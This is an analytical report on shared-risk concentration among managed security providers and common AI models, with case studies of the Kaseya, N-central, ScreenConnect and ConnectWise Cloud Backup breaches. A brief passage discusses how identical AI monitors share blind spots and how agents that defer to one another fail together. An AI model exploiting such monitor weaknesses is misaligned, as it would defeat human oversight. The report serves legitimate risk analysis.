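A deliberate attack can be given a probability, even though someone decides to carry it out, because the practice does not know when an intruder will come or whether the provider will stop the attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defend this use of probability in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. They recall that engineers once objected to giving software faults a probability because a design mistake is not a matter of chance. They think that objection and the similar one about deliberate attacks both rest on a misunderstanding of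 the uncertainty involved. Nobody has measured the 0.5%, however, which is the harder problem.

### How much shared risk is too much

If *s* is the chance that the provider fails, a practice that joins has a total breach risk of *s* + (1 − *s*) × 1%. This is below the 5% risk it would have alone as long as *s* is less than about 4%. At that threshold, the provider no longer reduces the average number of breaches, and about four-fifths of breaches come from total failures.

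The 0.5% in the example is well below that limit because the provider is ten times as reliable as a practice on its own. The provider needs a margin like this. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) cites a model by Asensio and colleagues in which moving firms to cloud providers makes the whole system more resilient only if the providers are much more resilient than the firms.

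Haldane and May attach a similar condition to central counterparties, companies that stand between the buyers and sellers of derivatives. Replacing many separate contracts with a single hub lowers the risk only if the hub is "extremely robust". Otherwise, the hub could spread problems to everyone, as a highly connected person can spread disease in an epidemic. They therefore want regulators to set the strictest requirements for the institutions whose failure would do the most harm, instead of aiming for the same small chance of failure, such as 0.1%, at every bank.

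The 4% limit could matter in practice if a provider's size attracts attackers. Gupta and Zhdanov assumed that it does. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses the attacker's costs and rewards to derive the size at which a shared system becomes the best target. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. In their model, the attacker's reward grows with the number of AI agents that depend on the shared system, while the cost of attacking it does not. Attackers gain more from softer targets until the system reaches the threshold size. Stronger defenses and a greater risk of getting caught raise that threshold.

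If a provider's chance of failure rises in proportion to its number of clients, starting from 0.5% at 1,000, it reaches 4% at 8,000, where joining stops being worthwhile. Splitting the original 1,000 practices among ten providers would then reduce each provider's risk to 0.05% and the average number of breaches from 15 to about 10.5. The proportional rule is probably too steep, since it implies that a provider with 40,000 clients would fail completely about once every five years. It also ignores the bigger security budget of a large provider, which may make it harder to break into than a small one. The case for ten small providers depends on whether the added risk from having more clients outweighs this advantage.

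Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish between criminals and governments. A criminal looking for profit will usually avoid the best-guarded target, but a government preparing for a conflict may hardly care about the cost. They conclude that a long record of small attacks is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophic one. They may be right, but if so, it is hard to see how any period without a catastrophic attack could count as evidence against their theory.

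### What a common AI model adds

Nagaraj and Lee's monograph centers on a mathematical argument about many AI agents built on one foundation model. Faults specific to individual agents average out as the number of agents grows, but a fault in the shared model does not. The expected shortfall therefore has a floor that adding agents cannot lower.

The same pattern holds for the practices. When each practice handles its own security, the number of breaches typically varies from year to year by about 0.7% of all practices, and quadrupling the number of practices halves that percentage. When they all share one provider, the variation is about 7%, however many practices join.

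A similar floor applies to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Identical monitors have the same blind spots, so adding more of them does not help much. Using different models does not fully solve the problem. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can fail together without sharing a model if they defer to one another more under stress. Ten providers with ten different models could have this problem if their systems all acted on one another's warnings without checking them.

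Their boldest claim is that monitoring and later detection cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm, so only prevention works. Copying patient records, for example, does irreversible harm because no backup can make them secret again. But the proof assumes that a review cannot stop an irreversible action. That assumption is doubtful for a managed detection and response (MDR) service, which may notice an intruder before the copying starts or interrupt it halfway.

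All the numbers in the monograph are assumptions chosen to illustrate the theory. They include how often an agent does harm, how severe the harm is, how many systems it reaches, how easily it spreads and how capable the attacker is. Nagaraj and Lee state that none come from real deployments, and they call estimating them the central open problem. They recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model in advance. The mathematics supports limiting dependence, but without measured numbers a regulator cannot use it to determine how much dependence is too much or what cost would be justified.

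The table leaves out silent degradation, in which an AI model keeps answering on time but more and more of its answers are wrong. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, considers this the most important failure, though his main concern is AI at regulated British financial firms. Tools that check whether the service is running do not detect the problem. Suppose such a fault raised each practice's chance of a separate breach from 1% to 10% for a year. About 100 practices would suffer breaches instead of 10, on different days and with different intruders. Each breach would look like bad luck, and only someone who could compare all the cases would see the common cause. Shelby adds that a single firm can neither see nor fix the dependence it shares with other firms on the same few AI companies.

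### Why 1,000 breaches in one week cost more than 1,000 in 20 years

Harm is not proportional to the number of breaches if the victims need the same technicians, although we have so far counted a year with 1,000 breaches as 1,000 times as bad as a year with one. Suppose the region's technicians can restore 20 practices a week, and each practice stays closed until it is restored.

When the practices guard themselves, about one a week needs help and the technicians reopen it within the week, so closures total about 50 practice-weeks a year. When one provider guards them all and fails, the technicians reopen 20 practices a week. The last 20 stay closed for 50 weeks, and the closures total 25,500 practice-weeks. If the chance of such a failure is 0.5% a year, the average loss is about 128 practice-weeks a year, plus about 10 from separate breaches.

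The shared provider cuts the average number of breaches from 50 to 15 but raises average closure from 50 practice-weeks a year to about 137. With ten independent providers, each provider failure causes only 300 practice-weeks of closure, and average closure falls to about 25 practice-weeks a year. In this version of the example, ten providers are better than one even when judged only by averages.

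*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* reaches the same conclusion for computers within a company's network. In most fields, such as investment, diversification leaves the expected loss unchanged and appeals only to people who dislike risk. In software, diversification also lowers the expected loss once repair time is counted. Computers with the same software have the same flaws, so an attack disables many of them together and repairs take longer. Companies that look only at the advantages of compatibility therefore buy too much of the same software.

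The practice-week figures depend heavily on repair speed. If the technicians could restore 67 practices a week, the single provider would do no worse than self-defense. If the provider could undo the damage everywhere with one remote command, all 1,000 practices might reopen within a week, and sharing would do much better. Whether a single fix can work everywhere depends on what failed. A provider can withdraw its own faulty rule from one console, but after an intruder has used that console, somebody may have to check each client's computers separately.

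A client's losses also depend on its own preparations. Lopez and Nkameni, who study how insurers can prepare for a cloud failure, divide an outage into the time before the client's backup plan starts, the time it runs, and the recovery after the service returns. Suppose a practice loses $4,000 a day when fully closed, the outage lasts ten days, and full recovery takes another four, during which the practice loses half as much per day on average. Without a plan, it loses $48,000. With a plan that starts after three days and halves the remaining loss, it loses $30,000. But if 1,000 practices call the same technicians to start their backup plans, many will wait longer than three days.

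Lopez and Nkameni advise insurers to balance their customers across cloud providers, much as a home insurer avoids covering too many houses on one floodplain. An insurer pays for all the losses in its portfolio, which gives it a reason to diversify that no single practice has.

Failures can do even more harm when they happen together, because patients and suppliers have fewer alternatives. If one dental practice closes for a week, patients with toothache can go to another. If a failure at a shared provider closes every practice in town, they may have nowhere to go, and a laboratory that makes crowns for all of them loses its orders at once. The practice-week count leaves out these losses.

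### The debate over software monoculture

Security experts argued about shared weaknesses in operating systems long before they argued about them in AI. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that most of the world's computers had the same weaknesses because they ran Microsoft's software. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002. A trade association that had complained about Microsoft's market power published the report, though it stated that the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

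Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. A spare computer of the same type protects against a random fault, since both machines are unlikely to break down on the same day, but it gives little protection against an attack that works on every computer of that type. Farmers who fear blight plant different crops instead of more of the same one. Lopez and Nkameni mention a case where redundancy failed for a physical reason. When a data center of the French cloud company OVHcloud burned in 2021, some customers found that their backups had been in the same building.

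Schneier (2010), one of the seven experts, later found three flaws in the argument, though he still considered a monoculture dangerous (*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*). First, computers with the same operating system differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. That helps explain why a virulent worm called Storm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and one system that experts have secured is safer than two that less skilled people maintain. Third, two or three varieties are far fewer than nature has, and a network with two systems is open to attacks on either.

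His point about cost favors managed providers, because they sell expert care for a standard system. Geer and colleagues also give that side some support. They worried most about ordinary users at the edges of the network, and thought that society could protect a few vital systems by concentrating skilled people around them. A provider gives small firms access to such people.

A managed provider, however, removes the differences that limited Storm. It gives its clients the same antivirus program, settings and updates, often on the same night. If Storm infected less than 1% of vulnerable computers because the rest differed in some way, a worm could infect a much higher proportion of computers that a provider keeps alike through one console.

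Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) noted that the benefit of diverse software is intuitive but that its effectiveness had not been quantified. Schneier's objection that two systems are little better than one is too pessimistic when separate clients use different providers. If half the practices use one provider and half another, and the two providers are independent, a single failure harms 500 practices instead of 1,000, and 6,500 practice-weeks are lost instead of 25,500. His objection holds when one organization runs both systems and an intruder can enter through either.

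### Where the comparison with banking fails

The physicist Neil Johnson warned against basing policy on models like Haldane and May's before statistical tests had confirmed them. He asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747, according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* His warning applies more strongly to security providers, because economists can estimate who owes what to whom from banks' published balance sheets, but no comparable public record shows which small firms depend on which tools and AI models.

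The mechanisms also differ. A bank's failure reaches other banks through unpaid loans and falling prices. Rival MSPs do not lend each other money, so an MSP's failure spreads when they use the same software or when an intruder moves from one client to another. Dense lending can absorb a small loss by dividing it among banks, but the harm from a stolen password is not divided in this way. The results of Acemoglu and colleagues therefore apply to shared repair capacity but hardly to the attack itself. Banks also depend on technology suppliers, and economists have studied how an attack on one supplier affected them.

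A failing provider could harm its rivals even if they shared no software, because its clients would all look for a replacement at the same time. If the rivals accepted them, the rivals' analysts would have more cases than they could handle, and existing clients would be less well protected. This resembles a fire sale, in which a failing bank sells assets quickly and the fall in prices hurts banks that never dealt with it but depend on the same market. Unlike those banks, which cannot avoid the fall in prices, the rival providers could avoid the harm by refusing new clients.

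Another difference is that regulators make banks hold capital, a reserve of their owners' money that absorbs losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because capital works only when the loss is in the same unit as the reserve and can be made good from later income. Money can compensate a dental practice for a week's closure, but it cannot make the patients' records private again. A reserve could still help a managed provider, because it would pay for repairs and give the owners more to lose.

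Banks in a panic can also borrow from a central bank, the lender of last resort. It can create as much money as they need within hours, and the panic may stop once people know it will do so. No institution can supply security repairs in this way. A government or an insurer could pay for 1,000 repairs at once, but neither could create the technicians to carry them out. Technicians at a rival provider could help, unless the same failure has struck their own clients.

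## Attacks that reached clients through a provider's systems and tools

On July 2, 2021, a criminal group called REvil used VSA, remote-management software from the platform vendor Kaseya, to spread ransomware, which makes a computer's files unreadable until the owner pays. The victims included schools in New Zealand, a town in Maryland and a Swedish supermarket chain. All of them either used VSA themselves or had their computers looked after by a company that did. REvil demanded about $70 million for a key that would unlock every machine. Technicians from rival providers helped with the response.

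Intruders later reached groups of clients through a South Korean IT provider in 2025 and through two other remote-management products, N-central and ScreenConnect, in 2026.

### How much of Kaseya's customer base the attack reached

Three days after the attack, Kaseya estimated that the intruders had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 direct customers, or 0.14%. Those 35,000 customers managed the computers of 800,000 to 1 million small businesses, and the ransomware reached 800 to 1,500 of these, or 0.08% to 0.19%.

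*Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021) reported that about 35 of the first 50 direct customers were MSPs. Later accounts put the number of direct customers at about 60 and often describe them all as MSPs, but if the same proportion holds, only about 42 were.

The percentages are low partly because Kaseya counted customers of all 27 of its products, while the intruders used only VSA. They used only the version of VSA that customers run on their own servers, according to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Most of the 35,000 customers may therefore never have been in danger. If 3,500 of them ran the vulnerable version, for example, the attack reached 1.4% of the customers it could have reached.

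The number of businesses affected also doesn't show how much they differed in size. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed its 800 stores for almost a week, including some in villages with no other food shop. Coop was affected by a flaw in a product chosen by Visma, a Norwegian company that managed some of its systems.

### Why it did not spread further

Kaseya says its quick reaction helped. It learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. on July 2 and shut down access to VSA within an hour. That was too late for Progressive Computing, an MSP in Yonkers, New York. In TechTarget's *MSP shares details of Kaseya VSA ransomware attack, recovery*, its co-founder Robert Cioffi recalls that the attack on his VSA console began at 10:49 a.m. Clients started phoning at about 12:15, and by 12:30 his staff knew that all 80 had lost their files. If the attackers moved as fast elsewhere, the shutdown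 could have saved only providers they had not yet reached.

Kaseya could shut down the cloud version of VSA itself, but it could only phone and email customers who ran VSA on their own servers and advise them to shut it down. The intruders were using the version on customers' servers and had apparently not touched the cloud version. CISA's guidance cites Kaseya as having no evidence of a breach at any cloud customer.

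The difference between Kaseya's two versions probably did more than the shutdown to limit the attack. It had an effect like that of the diversity Geer and colleagues wanted among operating systems, although Kaseya had not planned it for that purpose. A similar flaw in the cloud version might have exposed far more providers at once.

Kaseya also had a chance to prevent the attack. Researchers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure told the company about flaws in VSA on April 6, almost three months earlier, but Kaseya had fixed only some of them by the time of the attack.

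### Eighty clients and 17 days

Progressive Computing looked after about 2,500 machines, including 250 servers. Its technicians could restore the servers from backups, but someone had to reinstall Windows and restore the user's settings in person on each desktop and laptop. Cioffi told TechTarget that "100% of my customers needed us 100%," and the company had far too few technicians to help them all at once.

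The company got little repair work done in the first days because it was a holiday weekend and it had to wait for insurers, lawyers and forensic investigators before settling on a plan. Then the server meant to receive one of the first restored systems broke down. Other servers had too little disk space to hold both the damaged files and the restored ones.

A friend of Cioffi's from a group of fellow managed service providers sent six technicians, who flew in from around the country. Eventually, 27 organizations sent more than 50 people free of charge, according to CRN's *Kaseya Ransomware Victim Speaks Out* (2023). Within 17 days of the attack, they had recovered 95% of the machines, an average of 140 a day. The outside helpers worked mostly on desktops and laptops, which left Cioffi's senior engineers free to work on the servers.

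The intruders' haste also helped, because they spread the ransomware as widely as they could and did not stay to delete backups. Data in cloud services such as Microsoft 365 was unharmed, so clients still had their email once they had a working computer. A more patient intruder could have destroyed the backups first, leaving volunteers unable to restore the files without a decryption key.

Kaseya did not obtain a key that worked for all victims until July 23, four days after Progressive Computing had finished most of its repairs by a slower method. Such a key is the nearest thing to a single remedy for every client of every provider. *The Washington Post* later reported that the FBI had secretly held the key for some time.

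The 2021 attack spared nearly all providers, but volunteers could run short in a larger one, because each provider that is hit needs help and can't help others. If each needed 27 organizations to help it at the same time, there would be enough helpers only if no more than about 1 provider in 28 was hit. Helpers could go from one victim to the next, but the later victims' clients would stay closed for longer. Cioffi has since founded MSP911, a scheme through which volunteers advise providers after an attack, and hoped in 2023 that it would eventually send technicians as well.

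Progressive Computing lost 15% of its revenue and had regained it by 2023. This is a much smaller loss than in the earlier example, where damage to an MSP's reputation could, at worst, lose it every client. If other providers' clients are as forgiving, concern for reputation gives owners less reason to pay for precautions than that example assumed. But Progressive is only one company, the flaw was in its vendor's product, and it had worked hard to put things right.

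### One provider to South Korea's asset managers

In September 2025, South Korea rose to second place in the security company Bitdefender's monthly count of ransomware victims by country, with 25 victims. It is not normally among the most affected countries. The criminal group Qilin claimed all 25 victims, and all but one were financial firms.

Bitdefender's *The Korean Leaks* considers three explanations for such a cluster. The intruders might have broken into a company with access to all the victims, found a flaw in software that the victims all used, or bought a batch of stolen passwords. Bitdefender thought the first explanation was the most likely because it best explained how so many similar firms were breached so quickly. The *Korea JoongAng Daily* then reported on September 23 that more than 20 asset managers had suffered breaches and that one domestic IT provider managed systems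 for them. CybersecAsia names the provider as GJTec.

Bitdefender counts 33 victims in the whole campaign. Up to a dozen of these fall outside the newspaper's figure, and their link to the provider is less certain. Qilin published the names and documents of 28 of the 33 in three waves between September 14 and October 4. Few of its posts gave the amount of data, but those that did listed more than a million files in total.

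Unlike Progressive Computing's clients, these firms could not use backups to undo the damage. Nearly all the victims were also in one line of business, whereas the victims of the Kaseya attack were spread across many trades and countries. A provider that specializes in asset managers puts a noticeable part of one country's industry at risk, even with only a few dozen clients.

Qilin tried to take advantage of this. In its posts during the second wave, it threatened the whole Korean stock market and urged investors to withdraw their money. Partway through the third wave, it dropped the threat and went back to pressing individual firms for payment.

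It is unclear who carried out the break-in. Qilin rents its software and name to other hackers, and early in 2025 a group tied to the North Korean government became one of its partners. Bitdefender thinks this group was probably involved, mainly because the targets suited the group's aims and it had been quiet beforehand, but this is weak evidence. If Bitdefender is right, Nagaraj and Lee's distinction between criminals who want money and governments that hardly care about cost becomes harder to apply, since the same attack may serve both.

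Bitdefender also argues that break-ins at service providers are more common than tampering with software updates, which gets more attention. It gives no figures for this, and it sells the kind of monitoring service it recommends.

### N-central and the decision to switch off

The South Korean provider had one set of clients, whereas a flaw in remote-management software affects every provider that rents it, and they all have to react within days. This happened several times in 2026 with N-central, a product of Kaseya's competitor N-able.

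On August 3, N-able disclosed that intruders were exploiting a flaw that could give them control of an N-central console. The company had released an emergency fix within 24 hours of discovering the impact and told all customers to install it, according to *N-able N-central Flaw Sees Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). Huntress had by then seen the attack at one customer organization. Two days later, CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix N-central, according to *N-central обещала единое управление. Хакеры получили единый вход* (Antipov, 2026). The deadline did not bind private MSPs. By August 11, a group called Storm-1175 was using N-central for ransomware attacks on businesses, according to *Административный доступ без пароля* (Antipov, 2026).

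The fix was therefore at least a week old when news of ransomware came out. Some victims may have been slow to install it, and intruders may have reached others beforehand. The fix may also have been insufficient. In September, researchers warned N-able about unusual activity in a recently updated N-central system, and N-able released another fix, as Jones (2026) reported in *N-able issues patch for zero-day flaw*.

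In November, a researcher published more than 30 further flaws in N-central before N-able had fixed them. *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacks began shortly afterward and that N-able hurried out fixes for some of the flaws. The Dutch researchers had instead warned Kaseya privately, which gave the company almost three months that it did not fully use. Public disclosure put N-able under immediate pressure but gave criminals the same information as the providers.

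An MSP that hears of such a flaw can switch its console off until it has a fix it trusts. But the MSP also uses the console to monitor clients' computers and install their updates. Without it, technicians have to drive to each client or work by phone, and a second intruder may go unnoticed. Kaseya's cloud customers lost VSA on July 2, 2021, without any say in the decision, and Kaseya did not begin to restore it until July 11. A Swedish security specialist told Fortune (2021) that victims might take longer to recover because Kaseya's software was so central to managing their security and IT.

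As an example with invented figures, suppose that working without the console costs an MSP $100 per client per day, and that an attack through the console would cost each client $100,000. If a fix takes one day, switching the console off is worthwhile when the chance of an attack that day is more than 0.1%. If the fix takes nine days, the chance over the whole period has to be more than 0.9%.

The MSP's calculation is different if its contracts limit its liability to $6,000 per client, as in the example of the 1,000 clients. It then has a financial reason to switch the console off for a day only if the chance of an attack is more than about 1.7%, and for nine days only if the chance is more than 15%. When the chance is above the clients' threshold but below the MSP's, the MSP saves money by leaving the console on, even though its clients would be better off with it off. A full calculation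 would also include the danger from other intruders while nobody is watching, which raises both thresholds.

In November, an attack also disrupted two of N-able's shared email-security services, Mail Assure and SpamExperts Hosted Cloud, and the intruders may have stolen credentials, according to Arghire's *N-able Blames Service Disruption on Cyberattack* (2026). N-able had restored access by November 23, according to Arghire's *N-able Patches Critical Flaw Discovered After Mail Assure Cyberattack* (2026). A provider that used N-central to manage computers and Mail Assure to filter email had to deal with problems with both tools in the same month, because it had bought them from one vendor.

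### Ninety minutes in November 2026

ScreenConnect, made by the platform vendor ConnectWise, lets a technician control a computer remotely. In *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations*, Greig (2026) writes that Chinese government groups have repeatedly targeted it since 2024 because so many American businesses and government agencies use it. This fits Gupta and Zhdanov's assumption that size attracts attackers, although it is only Greig's explanation of the motive.

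On November 11, 2026, an intruder used several providers' ScreenConnect consoles to install software on their clients' computers. The figures in the press come from Huntress's *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays Across Hundreds*. Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* gives 286 computers at 47 organizations, probably from an early version of Huntress's count. The later figures are 288 computers at 48 organizations, and Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, adds that the intruder had compromised at least six managed service providers (MSPs).

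The attack compromised about a third of the computers within the first 10 minutes and all of them within about 90, according to *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026). Huntress first saw the activity just before 1 p.m. on the US east coast. ConnectWise publicly named a likely cause late that evening, apparently hours after the known intrusions had ended.

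That cause was an add-on that another developer had made for ScreenConnect. ConnectWise found it or related add-ons in about 400 customers' systems and disabled them, but stressed that having the add-on did not mean a system had been breached. As with Kaseya, the vendor could do this only in its own cloud, so customers with their own servers had to do so themselves. A dental practice would have depended on its MSP, on ConnectWise and on the maker of an add-on that someone had perhaps installed for one project and forgotten.

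Outside researchers did not fully agree on how the intruder got in. Two researchers at Blackpoint Cyber, another security company, linked the attack to a flaw that ConnectWise had fixed in September, and thought the victims had probably not installed the fix. Huntress had seen no sign of a new flaw and suspected that the intruder had taken over technicians' accounts. Prompt updating would have stopped an attack that used the September flaw, but not one that used technicians' accounts.

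The intruder's software could also have carried the attack from one client to others, but Huntress told Otto that such attempts had failed in every record it had checked so far. ConnectWise warned that disabling the add-on and changing passwords might not remove an intruder who was already inside, so someone still had to examine the affected computers.

A third of the computers were lost in 10 minutes, which left little time for a provider's analyst to read the first alert and phone the client. This is a good argument for letting software isolate machines automatically. An automated response in 89 seconds, the figure Sophos gives, would have been fast enough to save many of them. But the same power could do harm just as quickly if an intruder gained control of it or the model was faulty.

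### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Providers reached | Clients reached | Speed | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya, 2021 | About 35 MSPs among the first 50 customers counted | 800 to 1,500 | At one MSP, all 80 clients in under two hours | Cloud version apparently untouched, backups intact, perhaps the shutdown |
| South Korean provider, 2025 | 1 | More than 20, perhaps 33 | Publication over three weeks | Number of clients the provider had |
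| N-central, August 2026 | No reliable total | 1 seen by Huntress at first disclosure | Ransomware reported 8 days after disclosure | Fixes, which came in several rounds |
| ScreenConnect, November 2026 | At least 6 MSPs | 48 seen by Huntress | 90 minutes | Failed attempts to spread further, add-on disabled |

As in the earlier examples, the failure at Progressive Computing harmed every client. It had 80 clients with about 31 machines each. The known victims of the ScreenConnect attack average only eight organizations per MSP and six computers per organization. Either the intruder reached only some of each provider's clients, or Huntress could see only some of the damage.

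A flaw in a shared tool brought down only some of the providers that used it. Kaseya's 50 victims were a small fraction of its customers, and the ScreenConnect intruder reached at least six MSPs, while about 400 customers had a suspect add-on. The example in which a shared model makes all ten providers fail together is therefore too pessimistic for these attacks. Providers that rent the same software run different versions, install fixes on different days and choose different add-ons. Those differences shrink when a vendor moves its customers to one cloud service that it updates for everyone.

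The intruders used access that providers already had for ordinary work, and nothing suggests that they needed to corrupt a provider's AI model to get it. An MSP that stopped using AI would still have that access through its console. So far, actual cases provide much stronger evidence for the danger from a shared console than for the danger from a shared foundation model.

Shared security companies also helped people understand the attacks. Each ScreenConnect victim alone would have seen a few misbehaving computers, but Huntress could compare 48 organizations and recognize one attack. Bitdefender found the Korean cluster by comparing victims across countries. If a thousand dental practices had each handled their own security, nobody would have been able to make such comparisons.

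### The attacks that nobody counts

Kaseya had a reason to give a low number of victims, and its chief executive called the impact "greatly overstated" in the same statement. The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021) reported that security experts suspected the estimate was too low and that investigators were still finding victims. REvil had a reason to exaggerate and claimed more than a million infected devices. Across 1,500 businesses, that would be about 670 devices each, while Progressive Computing looked after 31 machines per client. At that rate the total would be about 47,000, so REvil's claim is hard to believe even allowing for a few large victims like Coop.

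The 2026 counts have a different weakness because a security company sees only its own customers. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact In ConnectWise Cloud Backup* (Burke, 2026) reports a Huntress analyst's statement that Huntress could not give a complete count for this reason after the October 2026 breach of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service. The figure of 48 organizations in the ScreenConnect attack is also a minimum. Leak sites such as Qilin's may omit firms that pay quickly.

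Accounts of recovery come from providers that survived. Cioffi thinks other owners in his position have lacked the courage to speak publicly, and an MSP that went bankrupt after an attack would have little reason to send someone to a conference. Seventeen days may therefore be a faster recovery than usual for a provider whose clients all fail at once. It may also be slower than usual, because CRN describes Progressive Computing as among the most thoroughly devastated of the MSPs.

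Attacks that a provider stops leave even less of a record. Another MSP, Avtex, told Fortune that it had detected the Kaseya attack on the Friday morning and taken steps to protect its clients, and that its systems were fully operational. That got a few lines in a news story, but most such successes get no coverage, because removing an intruder from one dentist's computer is not news. If an MSP prevents 50 small breaches a year for ten years and then fails all 80 of its clients in one morning, the press will report the 80 failures, but nobody will report the 500 breaches it prevented.

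## Attacks that used a provider's access to clients' cloud accounts

Remote-management software controls clients' computers, but many small organizations keep their email and documents in a cloud tenant. The 2021 attack through Kaseya's software did not affect that data. In October 2026, intruders targeted it directly with a credential belonging to Cloud Backup, a ConnectWise service that thousands of managed service providers (MSPs) used to protect their clients' files.

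### Why a backup service can enter every client's tenant

If the manager of the dental practice deletes a year of invoices by mistake, a backup service can restore them only if it has already copied them. The service therefore has to read every mailbox and shared folder every day, and it has to write to the tenant to restore the invoices. Nobody at the practice wants to approve each of these steps, so an administrator, probably a technician at the MSP, approves them all once, which gives the service standing access.

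Zorz (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*, explains that the service gets its own identity in the client's tenant, much like an employee's account, and can read and write data without anyone signing in. According to Huntress, the credential the service uses to identify itself works in every tenant that has approved the service, regardless of which MSP manages the tenant.

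When an employee signs in, Microsoft can ask for a code from their phone. This usual protection against stolen passwords doesn't work for the backup service's credential, because the service is a program and has no phone. Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps told Palmer (2026), in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, that anyone holding the credential can reach the same mailboxes and files as the service.

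Security services need similar access. A managed detection and response (MDR) service can lock an intruder out of the practice manager's email at 3 a.m. only if it already has permission to change accounts. If the client refused standing access, the service would have to wait for someone there to wake up and grant permission.

This is a weakest link in Varian's terms, and the client can do little to strengthen it. A practice with long passwords and well-trained staff is as exposed as a careless one if ConnectWise's credential is stolen.

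Permissions can also stay in place after people have forgotten granting them. ConnectWise bought the backup service from SkyKick in 2024, and some MSPs had been SkyKick customers for so long that ConnectWise thought they might not remember how to connect a tenant. Robert Cioffi of Progressive Computing, the MSP whose 80 clients all suffered ransomware in the Kaseya attack, told Burke that his staff had "touched SkyKick on a couple of projects". Since the breach, they have checked which outside services have access to each tenant they manage, which he says is a lot of work.

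### From the first sign-ins to the shutdown

The intruders had first tried, unsuccessfully, to guess passwords. From October 10 to 14, they made more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts at eight organizations, according to Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*.

On October 15 they used ConnectWise's credential instead. Huntress saw it in use between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, before dawn on the US East Coast. The sign-ins moved from tenant to tenant in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, so Huntress concluded that a script was working through a list of targets.

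ConnectWise began investigating the same day and published its first advisory on October 16. On October 17 it reported unauthorized access to the identities that Cloud Backup uses, and shut the service down. It also suspended SaaS Security, which monitors clients' cloud accounts, and Cloud Management, which handles users and licenses, because both sign in to Microsoft 365 in a similar way to Cloud Backup.

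David Raissipour, ConnectWise's chief technology officer, defended the decision in Haranas (2026), *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack*. He called it "incredibly disruptive" but said it immediately cut off any further access. ConnectWise saw some more activity after it revoked the credentials, but all of it failed, so the shutdown seems to have blocked some later attempts even though it came two days after the main wave.

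ConnectWise and Huntress give different accounts of how far the breach went. Raissipour said that the company had seen no activity in the two additional services and had suspended them as a precaution, but Huntress reported activity involving Cloud Management as well as Cloud Backup. The intruder's actions are also hard to distinguish from the vendor's own. In roughly 50 organizations that Huntress monitors, ConnectWise applications had given themselves administrator roles. Huntress suspected that ConnectWise's ordinary automation was responsible, but ConnectWise had not confirmed this when Zorz wrote.

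On October 21, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the breach to a group it calls Storm-0940. Microsoft describes the group as aligned with the Chinese state, active since 2021 and interested mainly in stealing data. The sign-ins used the same internet infrastructure as the failed password campaign, which is good evidence that one group did both but does not establish whom the group works for.

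The group's other targets include defense, semiconductor and energy companies, law firms and think tanks. Cioffi describes the victims of the ConnectWise breach as small businesses on Main Street. One possible explanation is that the intruders wanted only some of the tenants on their list, but trying every tenant was easier than choosing because the same credential worked for all of them.

### Eleven days without the service

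Raissipour hoped to restore Cloud Backup by the end of the week of October 21, but it did not return fully until October 28. The service has more than 4,000 components in Microsoft's cloud, and each needed new certificates. Finally, Microsoft took a couple of days to make sure that ConnectWise was not a scammer posing as SkyKick, because the application was still registered under SkyKick's name, Raissipour told Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO*.

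More than 2,300 MSPs lost the service, though earlier reports had put the number at several thousand. ConnectWise says over 100,000 providers use its platform, so the shutdown affected about 2% of them.

Until the service came back, those 2,300 MSPs could not use it to make new backups or restore old ones. Their clients' existing backups were safe, since ConnectWise stores them separately in encrypted form and found no sign that anyone had reached them. But a client hit by unrelated ransomware that week might have been unable to restore its data. ConnectWise let MSPs that needed to restore something reconnect first. SaaS Security was also off, so MSPs that relied on it lost a monitoring tool just when they had to look for intruders.

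ConnectWise could shut off access to every tenant by itself, but to restore it, MSPs had to grant permission again for each client. This took 5 to 10 minutes per tenant, according to Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*. For an MSP with 80 clients, that is between 7 and 13 hours of work. When ConnectWise restarted the service, it held back missed-backup warnings because MSPs would otherwise have immediately received hundreds of thousands of them.

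The MSPs also had to check whether an intruder had been in each client's tenant. ConnectWise was not authorized to investigate the tenants, but it ran training sessions every two hours, day and night, and prepared scripts to speed up the search. Keith Nelson, who runs an MSP in California, praised this help. His company employs someone full-time to watch the logs of clients' tenants, which he said smaller MSPs cannot afford.

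### How many tenants the intruders reached

| What was counted | Who counted | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants the intruders tried to enter with ConnectWise's credentials | Microsoft | More than 2,250 |
| Tenants with ConnectWise applications whose sign-ins Huntress reviewed | Huntress | More than 10,000 |
| Those with sign-in activity from the intruders' infrastructure | Huntress | About 1,000 |
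| Those where a sign-in appeared to succeed | Huntress | More than 300 |
| Early count of confirmed unauthorized access | Huntress | At least 162 |

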